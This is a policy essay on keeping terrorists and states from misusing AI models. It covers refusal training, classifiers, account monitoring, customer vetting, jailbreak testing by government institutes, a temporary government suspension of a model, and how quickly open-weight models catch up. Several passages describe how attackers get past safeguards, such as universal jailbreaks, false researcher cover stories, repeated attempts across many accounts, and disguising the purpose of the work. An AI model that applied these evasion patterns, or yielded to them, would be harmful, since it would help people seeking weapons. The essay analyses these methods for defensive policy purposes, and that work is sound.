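AI companies now also have to protect what their models discover. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, messages and stored files secret. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), released on 5 December, they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

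The New York Times had reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause.

A mathematical result is harder to guard than a set of weights. It may fit on a few pages, so a limit on outgoing data won't stop it, and one person can carry the central idea out in their head. Other researchers can also discover it independently. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this point in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

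Restricting the findings can still allow time to replace vulnerable systems before criminals learn how to attack them. How much time depends partly on whether the model's weights are kept secure, because a thief who stole the model that found a weakness could remove its safeguards and use it to work on the same problem without seeing the restricted papers.

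## Whether safeguards on closed models keep terrorists out

A terrorist who can't steal a closed model's weights can still open an account and ask the model for help. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to combine technical safeguards with checks on customers, and want governments to add mandatory testing and legal liability. They note that some AI systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around their safeguards before one succeeded.

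### What each layer catches

During refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining requests that would help someone cause serious harm. The model learns to refuse people who state a violent purpose or ask for something plainly dangerous. Refusals are less reliable when a request could have an innocent explanation, because the model has little information beyond the conversation.

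Developers then add filters, also called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read the conversation. One filter can check a request before it reaches the model, and another can check the answer before it reaches the user. The second catches dangerous material that a harmless-looking question has drawn out. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal activity suggests it is working on weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company expanded its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 with filters that read the model's internal activity.

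When a filter fires, it can pass the conversation to a weaker model instead of ending it, so that a student with an innocent question still gets a reply but an attacker gets less capable help. This is how filters work on Claude Fable 5, a very capable model that Anthropic released in June 2026, which falls back to a weaker Claude model.

Account monitoring tracks a user's requests over time, so it can catch someone whose requests look harmless one at a time but add up to a plan. OpenAI now looks across several conversations when it monitors high-risk users, and its newest models refuse a wider range of requests from those accounts. Monitoring requires records, so Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which some customers dislike. Even with monitoring, a ban often comes after the user has already received some answers.

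### When layers fail together

Hendrycks and colleagues compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another. Three layers that each miss a tenth of attempts would together let through one in 1,000 if they failed independently, but they would let through more if attempts that got past one layer were also more likely to get past the others.

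Now suppose that 5 per cent of attempts come with a cover story good enough to fool all three layers. Each layer still misses 10 per cent of attempts overall, so a developer who tested the layers one at a time would notice nothing wrong. For that to be true, each layer must miss about 5.3 per cent of the remaining attempts. The share that gets past all three is then:

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05*

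That means 50 attempts in 1,000 succeed instead of one, nearly all because of the shared weakness. A fourth layer that the same cover story could get past would make almost no difference. The developer would gain more from a layer that uses different evidence, such as who the customer is.

An attacker can also keep trying. Even if each attempt has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If the company bans an account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker needs about 100 accounts. Getting them is a nuisance if accounts are free and anonymous, but a serious obstacle if each one requires a verified identity.

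### Checking the customer

Know-your-customer checks let a developer apply different safeguards to different users. Hendrycks and colleagues would give a virologist access to sensitive capabilities after verification, and keep tighter safeguards on new anonymous accounts. The checks can also stop a banned user from signing up again.

The proposal takes screening by DNA synthesis companies as a precedent. These companies can check what an order contains and whether the buyer is a real laboratory. An AI company can likewise check the request and the customer.

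An AI company has a much harder time checking requests than a DNA company does. A DNA order specifies what the customer will receive, whereas the answer to a question about a virus could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. But the two kinds of screening also support each other. A group that gets good advice from a model may still need to order DNA, so a careful DNA company can stop a plot that an AI company missed.

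Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer wider access to customers they have vetted. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits selected institutions that already have a service agreement, after considering their biosafety and security controls. In 2025 Anthropic said it manually vetted the users it exempted from its filters, with checks that included their organisation's legitimacy and information security. It also paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked logins. This is sensible, because vetted accounts have fewer safeguards and are therefore attractive to thieves.

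Vetting can't reliably detect a sympathiser with a job at an approved laboratory. Front companies are another risk, as the chip-smuggling cases show, although a small group would struggle to invent a convincing research institute. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest removing some safeguards for enterprise customers in general. That seems too permissive for biology, since an enterprise account shows only that the customer has a business.

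### A test built around terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, which also tracks plots involving AI, tested what models would tell someone planning an attack. Its pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 leading models, 23 open-weight and four closed. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the results in July.

The questions were all in English and covered 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse. Testers asked each question once and did not follow up or try to get around refusals. They judged whether an answer gave real assistance by comparing it with what a competent person could find through web searches in about the same time.

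| Result, all models pooled | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | 57% |
| Initial refusal, followed by the content anyway | 15% |
| Real assistance beyond a web search | About a third |
| Compliance when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Compliance when the user claimed to be doing research | 42% |

The categories overlap, so the shares don't add up to 100 per cent.

Most of these answers came from open-weight models. If each model gave the same number of answers, the four closed models supplied about 15 per cent of the total. The 27 models also included two open-weight models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Without those two, the rate of full refusals would rise from 57 to about 61 per cent, on the same assumption.

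Tech Against Terrorism did not publish a separate rate for closed models with these headline results. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond easily available information. Only four of the models tested were closed, so at least 11 of those 15 were open-weight. Claude ranked among the safest models, but so did Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that the split between good and bad results did not match the split between closed and open models.

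The most worrying result is that compliance more than doubled when the user claimed to be a researcher, even though the technical content of the request stayed the same. Anyone can make that claim. A developer can respond by verifying researchers, or by blocking the most dangerous subjects whatever reason a user gives.

Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused around 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only around a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection and about planning or carrying out operations with AI agents. Developers seem to have concentrated their safeguards on the questions they expected.

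A persistent attacker would probably get more help than the pilot measured, since real users can rephrase a question or continue the conversation. But because the pilot graded one answer at a time, it couldn't test whether a company would later have noticed the user and closed the account. It also compared the texts themselves rather than what people could do with them. An answer can be better than a web search without making an attack more likely to succeed, as the laboratory trial of novices suggests for biology.

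### How long experts take to defeat the safeguards

Government institutes do more to test safeguards than ask a single question. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. The UK's AISI had found one in every system it tested by December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

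Some models had become much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the newer one. Davies (2025), who works at AISI, describes an increase from ten minutes to seven hours in *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies also reports that defeating protections against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

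Seven hours is still less than a day's work, so a terrorist group with the right expert could spare the time. But few people have the necessary skill, and AISI's testers often have advantages that an outsider lacks. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company gave them unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance and models without some of the usual protections. It also switched off certain safeguards so that they could test the others separately. An attacker without that help would probably need longer and would risk a ban.

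The hours it takes to find a jailbreak matter less if somebody shares it. Many novices can use one expert's technique until the developer finds and blocks it, so companies pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. Automation could also reduce the need for experts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. Davies found that capability explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and attributed progress on safeguards to engineering effort. A company that puts little effort into safeguards can therefore release a very capable model that is easy to misuse.

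Developers report further gains since then. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an attacker could try ten unrelated jailbreaks, each with the remaining 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one would work about 59 per cent of the time. The filters and account monitoring have to stop the requests that the model fails to refuse.

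Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had government institutes, private firms and its own staff spend thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find one, and aims to make the search slow and expensive enough that it can catch the attacker first.

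### What false alarms cost

Attackers are a tiny fraction of users, so even an accurate filter blocks far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose a company receives ten million biology questions a day and ten come from attackers. A filter that catches 99 per cent of harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will stop nearly all ten, along with about 100,000 harmless ones. The company can't investigate that many blocked questions every day.

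When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it accepted a very high rate of false alarms from a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. In August it retrained the filter and reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Patients asking about laboratory results and students learning biology benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic says professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use Fable for their work.

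A filter that blocks virology in general hinders medicine, though less so for scientists who qualify for special access. It also gives some protection against people who falsely claim to be researchers, because it doesn't depend on whether the user is telling the truth.

Cyber safeguards can also hinder legitimate work, because finding a flaw in software is the first step towards both repairing it and exploiting it. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including some that didn't seem related to cybersecurity. But better training can ease the trade-off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones.

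### Government testing and liability

A company that tests its own safeguards has a commercial reason to pass them. It also can't test for every risk, because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want compulsory government tests of whether a model could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, or make the work much easier for experts.

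American policy is narrower and mostly voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

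The order states that its section on model releases does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. Its benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities, so it doesn't cover biology or test whether safeguards would stop a terrorist. Other government tests cover both. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) voluntary agreements with the leading companies extend to biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic has also promised officials early access to its safeguards as well as its models. But these arrangements depend on companies' cooperation, and ordinary attack planning gets much less attention.

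Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on their proposed presumption of partial liability to keep safeguards improving between tests. They doubt that licensing would work, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

Liability should work best for harms common enough to appear in a company's accounts, such as fraud and ransomware. It works less well for a pandemic, because a company worth $50 billion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage and so has no more to lose than if the damage were $50 billion. Compulsory insurance could help, since insurers would want evidence of good safeguards, but insurers couldn't cover the largest losses either. Victims would also have to show which model the attacker had used.

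### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On the afternoon of 12 June, ten days after the voluntary order, the American government used a compulsory power to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two Anthropic models. The company had released both on 9 June as versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the public, while Mythos 5, with fewer, was for selected partners working on cyber defence.

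Anthropic shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to immediately check users' nationality. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Officials lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Customers regained access the next day.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named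 the models, so others could check the claim.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong.

No government could have withdrawn a published model this way. Withdrawing a closed model cuts off everyone who relies on the developer's service, including any terrorists, and the developer can restore access to chosen customers first. The developer can also fix a weakness for every user at once, which is probably more useful day to day. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi family, was among the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests, and officials had no comparable way to withdraw it.

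The episode also shows that the power is blunt, because nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is a terrorist. The people who lost access included defenders repairing software. Better customer checks would have allowed a narrower restriction. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, and it wants future decisions to follow a transparent process set out in law. Researchers and companies may also become slower to report minor weaknesses if doing so can shut down a product.

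Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much capability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low for added capability if Anthropic's comparison is right. A published technique that let any novice use a model for many kinds of attack would rate as severe on every measure, and would be a much better reason to withdraw the model.

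### Who is kept out, and of what

The same model's safeguards can stop one attacker but not another. The table gives a rough judgement for the best-defended closed models in late 2026.

| | Novices | Skilled groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mostly kept out | Slowed, with less help from the best models | Not reliably kept out |
| Cyberattacks | Mostly kept from running a serious attack | Slowed, but can still get routine help | Little affected |
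| Ordinary attack planning | Often able to get help | Little affected | Little affected |

If it takes an expert to defeat a model's safeguards, a novice who hoped the model would replace a biology expert still needs expert help. The novice would also need many answers over weeks or months, since a first answer rarely solves a laboratory problem, and each further question gives the company another chance to notice. However, this protection depends on the company, and AISI found that it varied greatly between providers.

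A trained biologist can ask narrower questions that look like normal research, so refusal training is weak against such a person. A broad filter on virology is much stronger, but Fable's filter would still leave the biologist with a weaker model, general scientific knowledge and help with tasks outside biology. How much the filter hinders a group with real expertise therefore depends on how much the best model would have added. Such a group would also have reason to put considerable effort into a false identity good enough to get special access.

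States can supply real scientists, real institutions and plausible projects. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* says the report contains five case studies of advanced biological research that might have helped with weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists had got around controls on users in blocked regions and disguised the purpose of their work. In May, one of them asked Claude for help with a grant application to experiment on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus.

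Anthropic banned the accounts, but it was unsure what the scientists intended and did not name their countries. The cases don't prove that any government was using Claude to develop a weapon. They show that determined professionals got past the first layers of safeguards and that monitoring later caught at least some of them, though the number it missed is unknown.

Monitoring has more chances to detect a cyberattack, because an AI agent breaking into a network may take hundreds of steps. If monitoring had a 2 per cent chance of detecting each step, independently of the others, it would have an 87 per cent chance of detecting at least one of 100 steps. A novice who relies on the model for the whole attack could be detected at any stage. But monitoring has to work quickly, because an agent can finish a break-in within hours, and banning the user afterwards won't undo the damage.

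Skilled hackers can do the suspicious parts themselves and use a model for ordinary programming, which no company could block without losing its customers. They can also disguise an attack as defensive testing. Safeguards still stop them from giving a leading model a target and letting it work unattended, which would be the easiest option. Losing that option somewhat slows a state with its own hackers, but North Korea's hackers were stealing successfully before these models existed. Such a state's intelligence service could also try to take over the account of a trusted cyber defender.

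Safeguards are weakest against ordinary attack planning. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots by posing as teenagers planning violence. Perplexity assisted in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97 per cent, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks* reports that Claude did best but refused only 68 per cent of the time, while Snapchat's My AI refused in 54 per cent of exchanges. The companies that run these chatbots can monitor and change all of them.

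Several of the companies have changed their models since the test. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced newer ones, and OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests for help with violent attacks. Better refusals should stop people who reveal that they want to do harm, but they can't do much about questions that thousands of innocent people also ask, such as when a building opens or how to get there.

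A novice planning a knife attack can therefore easily get some help, though often no more than a search engine would give. Skilled groups and states hardly need the help. The company may do the most good by noticing when a user keeps bringing up violence and alerting the police. According to Finnish court records, a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to research a stabbing attack. A refusal might only have sent the teenager to another website, but a warning to somebody nearby could have prevented the attack. The same monitoring would also flag many people who are angry, curious or writing fiction, so companies need a high threshold for reporting anyone.

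## Open-weight models and how long denial can last

A terrorist who can't get past a closed model's safeguards can download an open-weight model instead. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it, so weight security and customer checks can't keep it from rogue actors. The developer can't recall the model, and users can generally remove its safeguards.

When a model's weights are published, chips smuggled to China can also end up helping terrorists. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). If the accusation is true, those chips may have helped make a model that a terrorist group can now download. For someone mainly worried about terrorists, that is a better reason to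 care about smuggling to China than the chance that the smugglers will one day supply North Korea.

### A red line on expert virologists

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree to ban publishing the weights of models above certain levels of capability, such as a model as skilled as an expert virologist. The ban would not affect most open-weight models, and every government has a reason to want it, since a terrorist's pathogen could spread to any country.

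*Superintelligence Strategy* takes the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, which is not very encouraging because the Convention has no inspectors. The paper's own comparison of strategies lists it as an example of low control, a level below the IAEA. A ban on publishing models would be easier to check in one respect, because a company can't publish a model secretly, whereas the Soviet Union hid its bioweapons programme for years. Somebody could still leak a model anonymously.

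Deciding which models the ban covers would be harder. OpenAI's o3 beat most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. In January 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scores slightly above o3 on Epoch AI's general capability index. The index doesn't measure virology, and the difference is well within the margin of error, but open-weight models may already have crossed a red line defined by an exam. They may not have crossed one that requires practical help in a laboratory, because novices with leading mid-2025 models did little better there than novices without them.

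A laboratory trial comes closer to measuring the danger, but it is slow. Hong and colleagues' trial ran for eight weeks, whereas Moonshot gave itself 11 days after launching Kimi K3 to publish the weights. Testers would need either a rule that makes developers wait or an exam that everyone trusts. They would also have to test the model with its refusals removed and leave a margin for improvements other people make after release.

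AISI and CAISI already test models for biological risks, so they are obvious candidates for the job. But the Chinese government is unlikely to let British and American officials decide what Chinese companies may publish. China would need its own institute, and other countries would need a reason to trust its results.

Enforcement has to come before a model's weights are published, because nobody can retrieve the copies afterwards. Licence terms offer little protection. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway.

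Each state would have to police its own developers, and few have rules for this. *Beyond the Binary* found no common standard in 2025 for when to publish weights, so one company could release a model that another considered too dangerous. The EU's code of practice covers open models but is voluntary. The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

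### What Moonshot published

Moonshot's releases in the second half of 2026 give some idea of how a Chinese developer behaves without a red line, although the evidence is about hacking rather than virology.

The company launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it in between and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how far a model could get towards exploiting 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. K3 scored 32 per cent, while the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24 per cent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, which the strongest models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

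K3 also trailed on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests, and the network had no defenders.

The institutes described K3 as significantly below the most capable models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. No model had done that before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April. Less than four months later, Moonshot had published K3, which could sometimes do the same, as The Decoder confirms. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who made ten independent attempts on such a network would have about a 65 per cent chance of success.

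Moonshot was more careful with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October. The model is K3 with a great deal of extra training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise during this training and traced the rise to security material in the general data and a set of security tasks on which the model practised. The company removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

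It then measured the effect of the removal, which developers rarely do in public. The test covered recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on, and allowed three attempts at each. The original K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, a version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent, and the published version solved 81 per cent.

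Moonshot therefore kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points it had gained since K3. The two launches were 99 days apart, so at that rate the missing 9.5 points represent about 16 days of progress. Because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale, a calculation based on the odds of success gives a longer estimate of about 27 days. Either way, the removal set the model back by a few weeks. It may not have delayed attackers even that long, because Moonshot also reported a score of 85.7 per cent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open-weight model.

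These are Moonshot's figures on its own test. AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro independently, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than the older ones. Neither model completed the hardest range. In June the American government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, but by November people in any country could download a model that did about as well on those ranges.

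### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Removing training data may work better for biology than for hacking. Hacking depends on general programming skill, which no developer wants to give up, while making a pathogen depends more on particular facts and methods that a model could lack and still be useful.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data and then trained models from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and lost no noticeable ability elsewhere. They also held up well when the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge with about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after training failed much sooner.

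Moonshot AI started filtering later in the process. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained K3, so it would have kept much of what K3 had learned about security. That may partly explain why the filtering achieved so little.

The biology result has two large caveats. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth as many as K3, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. A novice who doesn't know what to look for would lose a lot of help, but a group with a biologist who can find the right papers would lose less. Vaccine researchers would lose some help too, though they could apply for special access to a closed model.

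### Whether Chinese developers would agree

Filtering would make a red line easier for a company like Moonshot to accept, because the company could keep publishing models that are excellent at programming but contain little knowledge of virology. Moonshot has also shown some restraint without a treaty. Maier reports that it doesn't want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability and considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months.

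But unlike the proposed red line, Moonshot's principle compares a new model with what closed companies already offer, so the limit rises whenever they release something better. Moonshot could therefore publish a model with an expert virologist's skills a few months after an American company began selling access to one. The red line would prohibit that however capable the closed models had become.

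The ban would also hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic already keep the weights of their best models private, while Moonshot and DeepSeek win customers by publishing theirs. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation". He also warned countries against stretching the idea of national security to put their own interests first, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Beijing would see an American proposal to restrict open-weight models in general as doing just that. China is more likely to accept a ban on one kind of biological expertise, since it gains nothing from terrorists who can make pathogens.

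### How far open models trail closed ones

Without a red line, denial lasts only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. Several groups have estimated how long that takes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for both hacking and general ability. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, some with private questions. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each open model with the first closed model that scored as well on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

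| What the estimate compares | Lag |
|---|---|
| Government cyber tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |

The private benchmarks probably show the larger gap because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The shortest estimates may therefore understate how far open models lag. For hacking, a lag of four to seven months seems reasonable. That is shorter than in 2025, though AISI's December results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since July.

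A gap of that size does not mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a four-month lead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long.

There is no equally good estimate for biology, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other abilities. The general estimates suggest a range of a few months to ten months.

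These figures show when the weights become available, but the first open model to reach a given level tends to be enormous. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about three servers. Smaller models catch up later. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year or less. For a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model today, the rough timetable would be:

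| Time since the ability first appeared | Who can have it without safeguards |
|---|---|
| At once | Anyone who steals the weights |
| 4 to 7 months | Anyone who can buy or rent about three servers |
| Up to a year | Anyone with a powerful home computer |

The last row is the least certain, because Epoch measured performance on general benchmarks and a small model may do worse on a long attack. Governments can gain a little time by starting before the closed model is released. If officials get access 30 days before then, as the June executive order allows, a six-month lag gives them seven months.

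The lag also depends on whether a few companies keep releasing their weights. Falling training costs and distillation help followers keep up, but those followers can still choose not to publish. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all stopped releasing their best weights, the lag would start growing immediately. An agreement among a handful of developers could therefore prolong denial more than tighter security at a company whose weights nobody has stolen.

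### What people would lose

Open weights have benefits, and an overly broad ban would eliminate many of them. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. A business can adapt the model to its work and rely on it not to change. Safety researchers can examine a model's internals, which some of AISI's research requires.

Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was clearly weaker at the task. The savings have attracted American companies. The coding start-up Cursor built one of its agents with help from a Kimi model, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for some simpler work, according to Fortune (2026). Evidence on the wider economic value of open models is thin, but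 *Beyond the Binary* cites a surge in contributors to open AI projects from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

Nobody can recall open weights, and even that is part of their appeal. A company that depends on a downloaded model would have kept working through the 18 days when Fable 5 was unavailable.

Defenders use these models too. Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach linked to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but Delangue's argument fits a technology company with engineers on call.

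Most of these benefits don't require expert virology, so the proposed red line would leave them largely intact. A similar line for hacking would sacrifice much more of the benefit, because programmers who want to repair a flaw need the same skill to find it as attackers do.

### Resilience and adaptation buffers

If denial lasts only months, effort might do more good elsewhere. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues this in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a new AI ability spends a great deal on it, and then the cost falls until many people can afford it. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. Trying to restrict the ability permanently would mean controlling smaller and smaller amounts of computing power, and so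 monitoring more people.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They doubt that states can enforce nonproliferation, and think that trying would make society more fragile because a few companies would control AI and their failures would affect everyone. They would put most defences where attacks occur. A request for a model to write a persuasive email doesn't show whether a salesperson or a fraudster will send it, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud when the message arrives. The equivalent defences against biological attacks are screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early.

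Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this by presenting nonproliferation as a way to gain time. They want governments to use that time to protect infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and limit the damage in other ways. They also expect politicians to be more willing to fund these measures once AI is prominent and the economy is growing. Both sides want to use the time before a dangerous ability spreads, but they disagree mainly about how much control to accept in order to extend it.

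A simple sum helps here. Leaving aside any early access:

*time exposed = time needed to build the defence − lag*

Suppose water companies need 24 months to replace vulnerable equipment, and open-weight models match a new hacking ability after six. The companies are exposed for 18 months. A red line that delayed publication by another six months would reduce that to 12, and so would finishing the work six months sooner. The right mix of the two depends on which is easier to achieve, and that varies with the threat.

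For browsers, delivering fixes faster looks easier than keeping capable models from attackers. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the updates reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, so the defence is to deliver the fix sooner after publishing it. Firefox's developers can work on that without stopping anyone from using GLM-5.3. Water companies have less room to speed up their repairs, so they gain more from delaying attackers' access to such models.

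Delay helps most in biology. Within a few months, DNA synthesis companies could tighten their screening and governments could buy masks. But a new vaccine can take most of a year to reach the public, even with an effort like the one against Covid. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defending at the point of attack is weaker when the attack replicates itself and the best defence may not exist yet. Toner's objection is also weaker against the virologist red line than against chip controls, because the red line would apply to only a few developers and wouldn't require monitoring home computers.

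Neither approach helps unless defenders use the extra time to prepare. In its July analysis, AISI urged them to do so before open-weight models caught up with the abilities closed models had shown that spring. By November, one open-weight model had caught up with Mythos 5 on AISI's three new ranges, so organisations that still can't detect an intruder on their networks are already late in preparing.

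## Resolution 1540, Nunn–Lugar and the Nuclear Security Summits as models for AI

An international ban on publishing the most dangerous models would need support from governments that distrust one another. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nonproliferation Treaty as a precedent, crediting it with uniting powers to keep fissile material from terrorists. That description is generous, since the treaty chiefly governs states.

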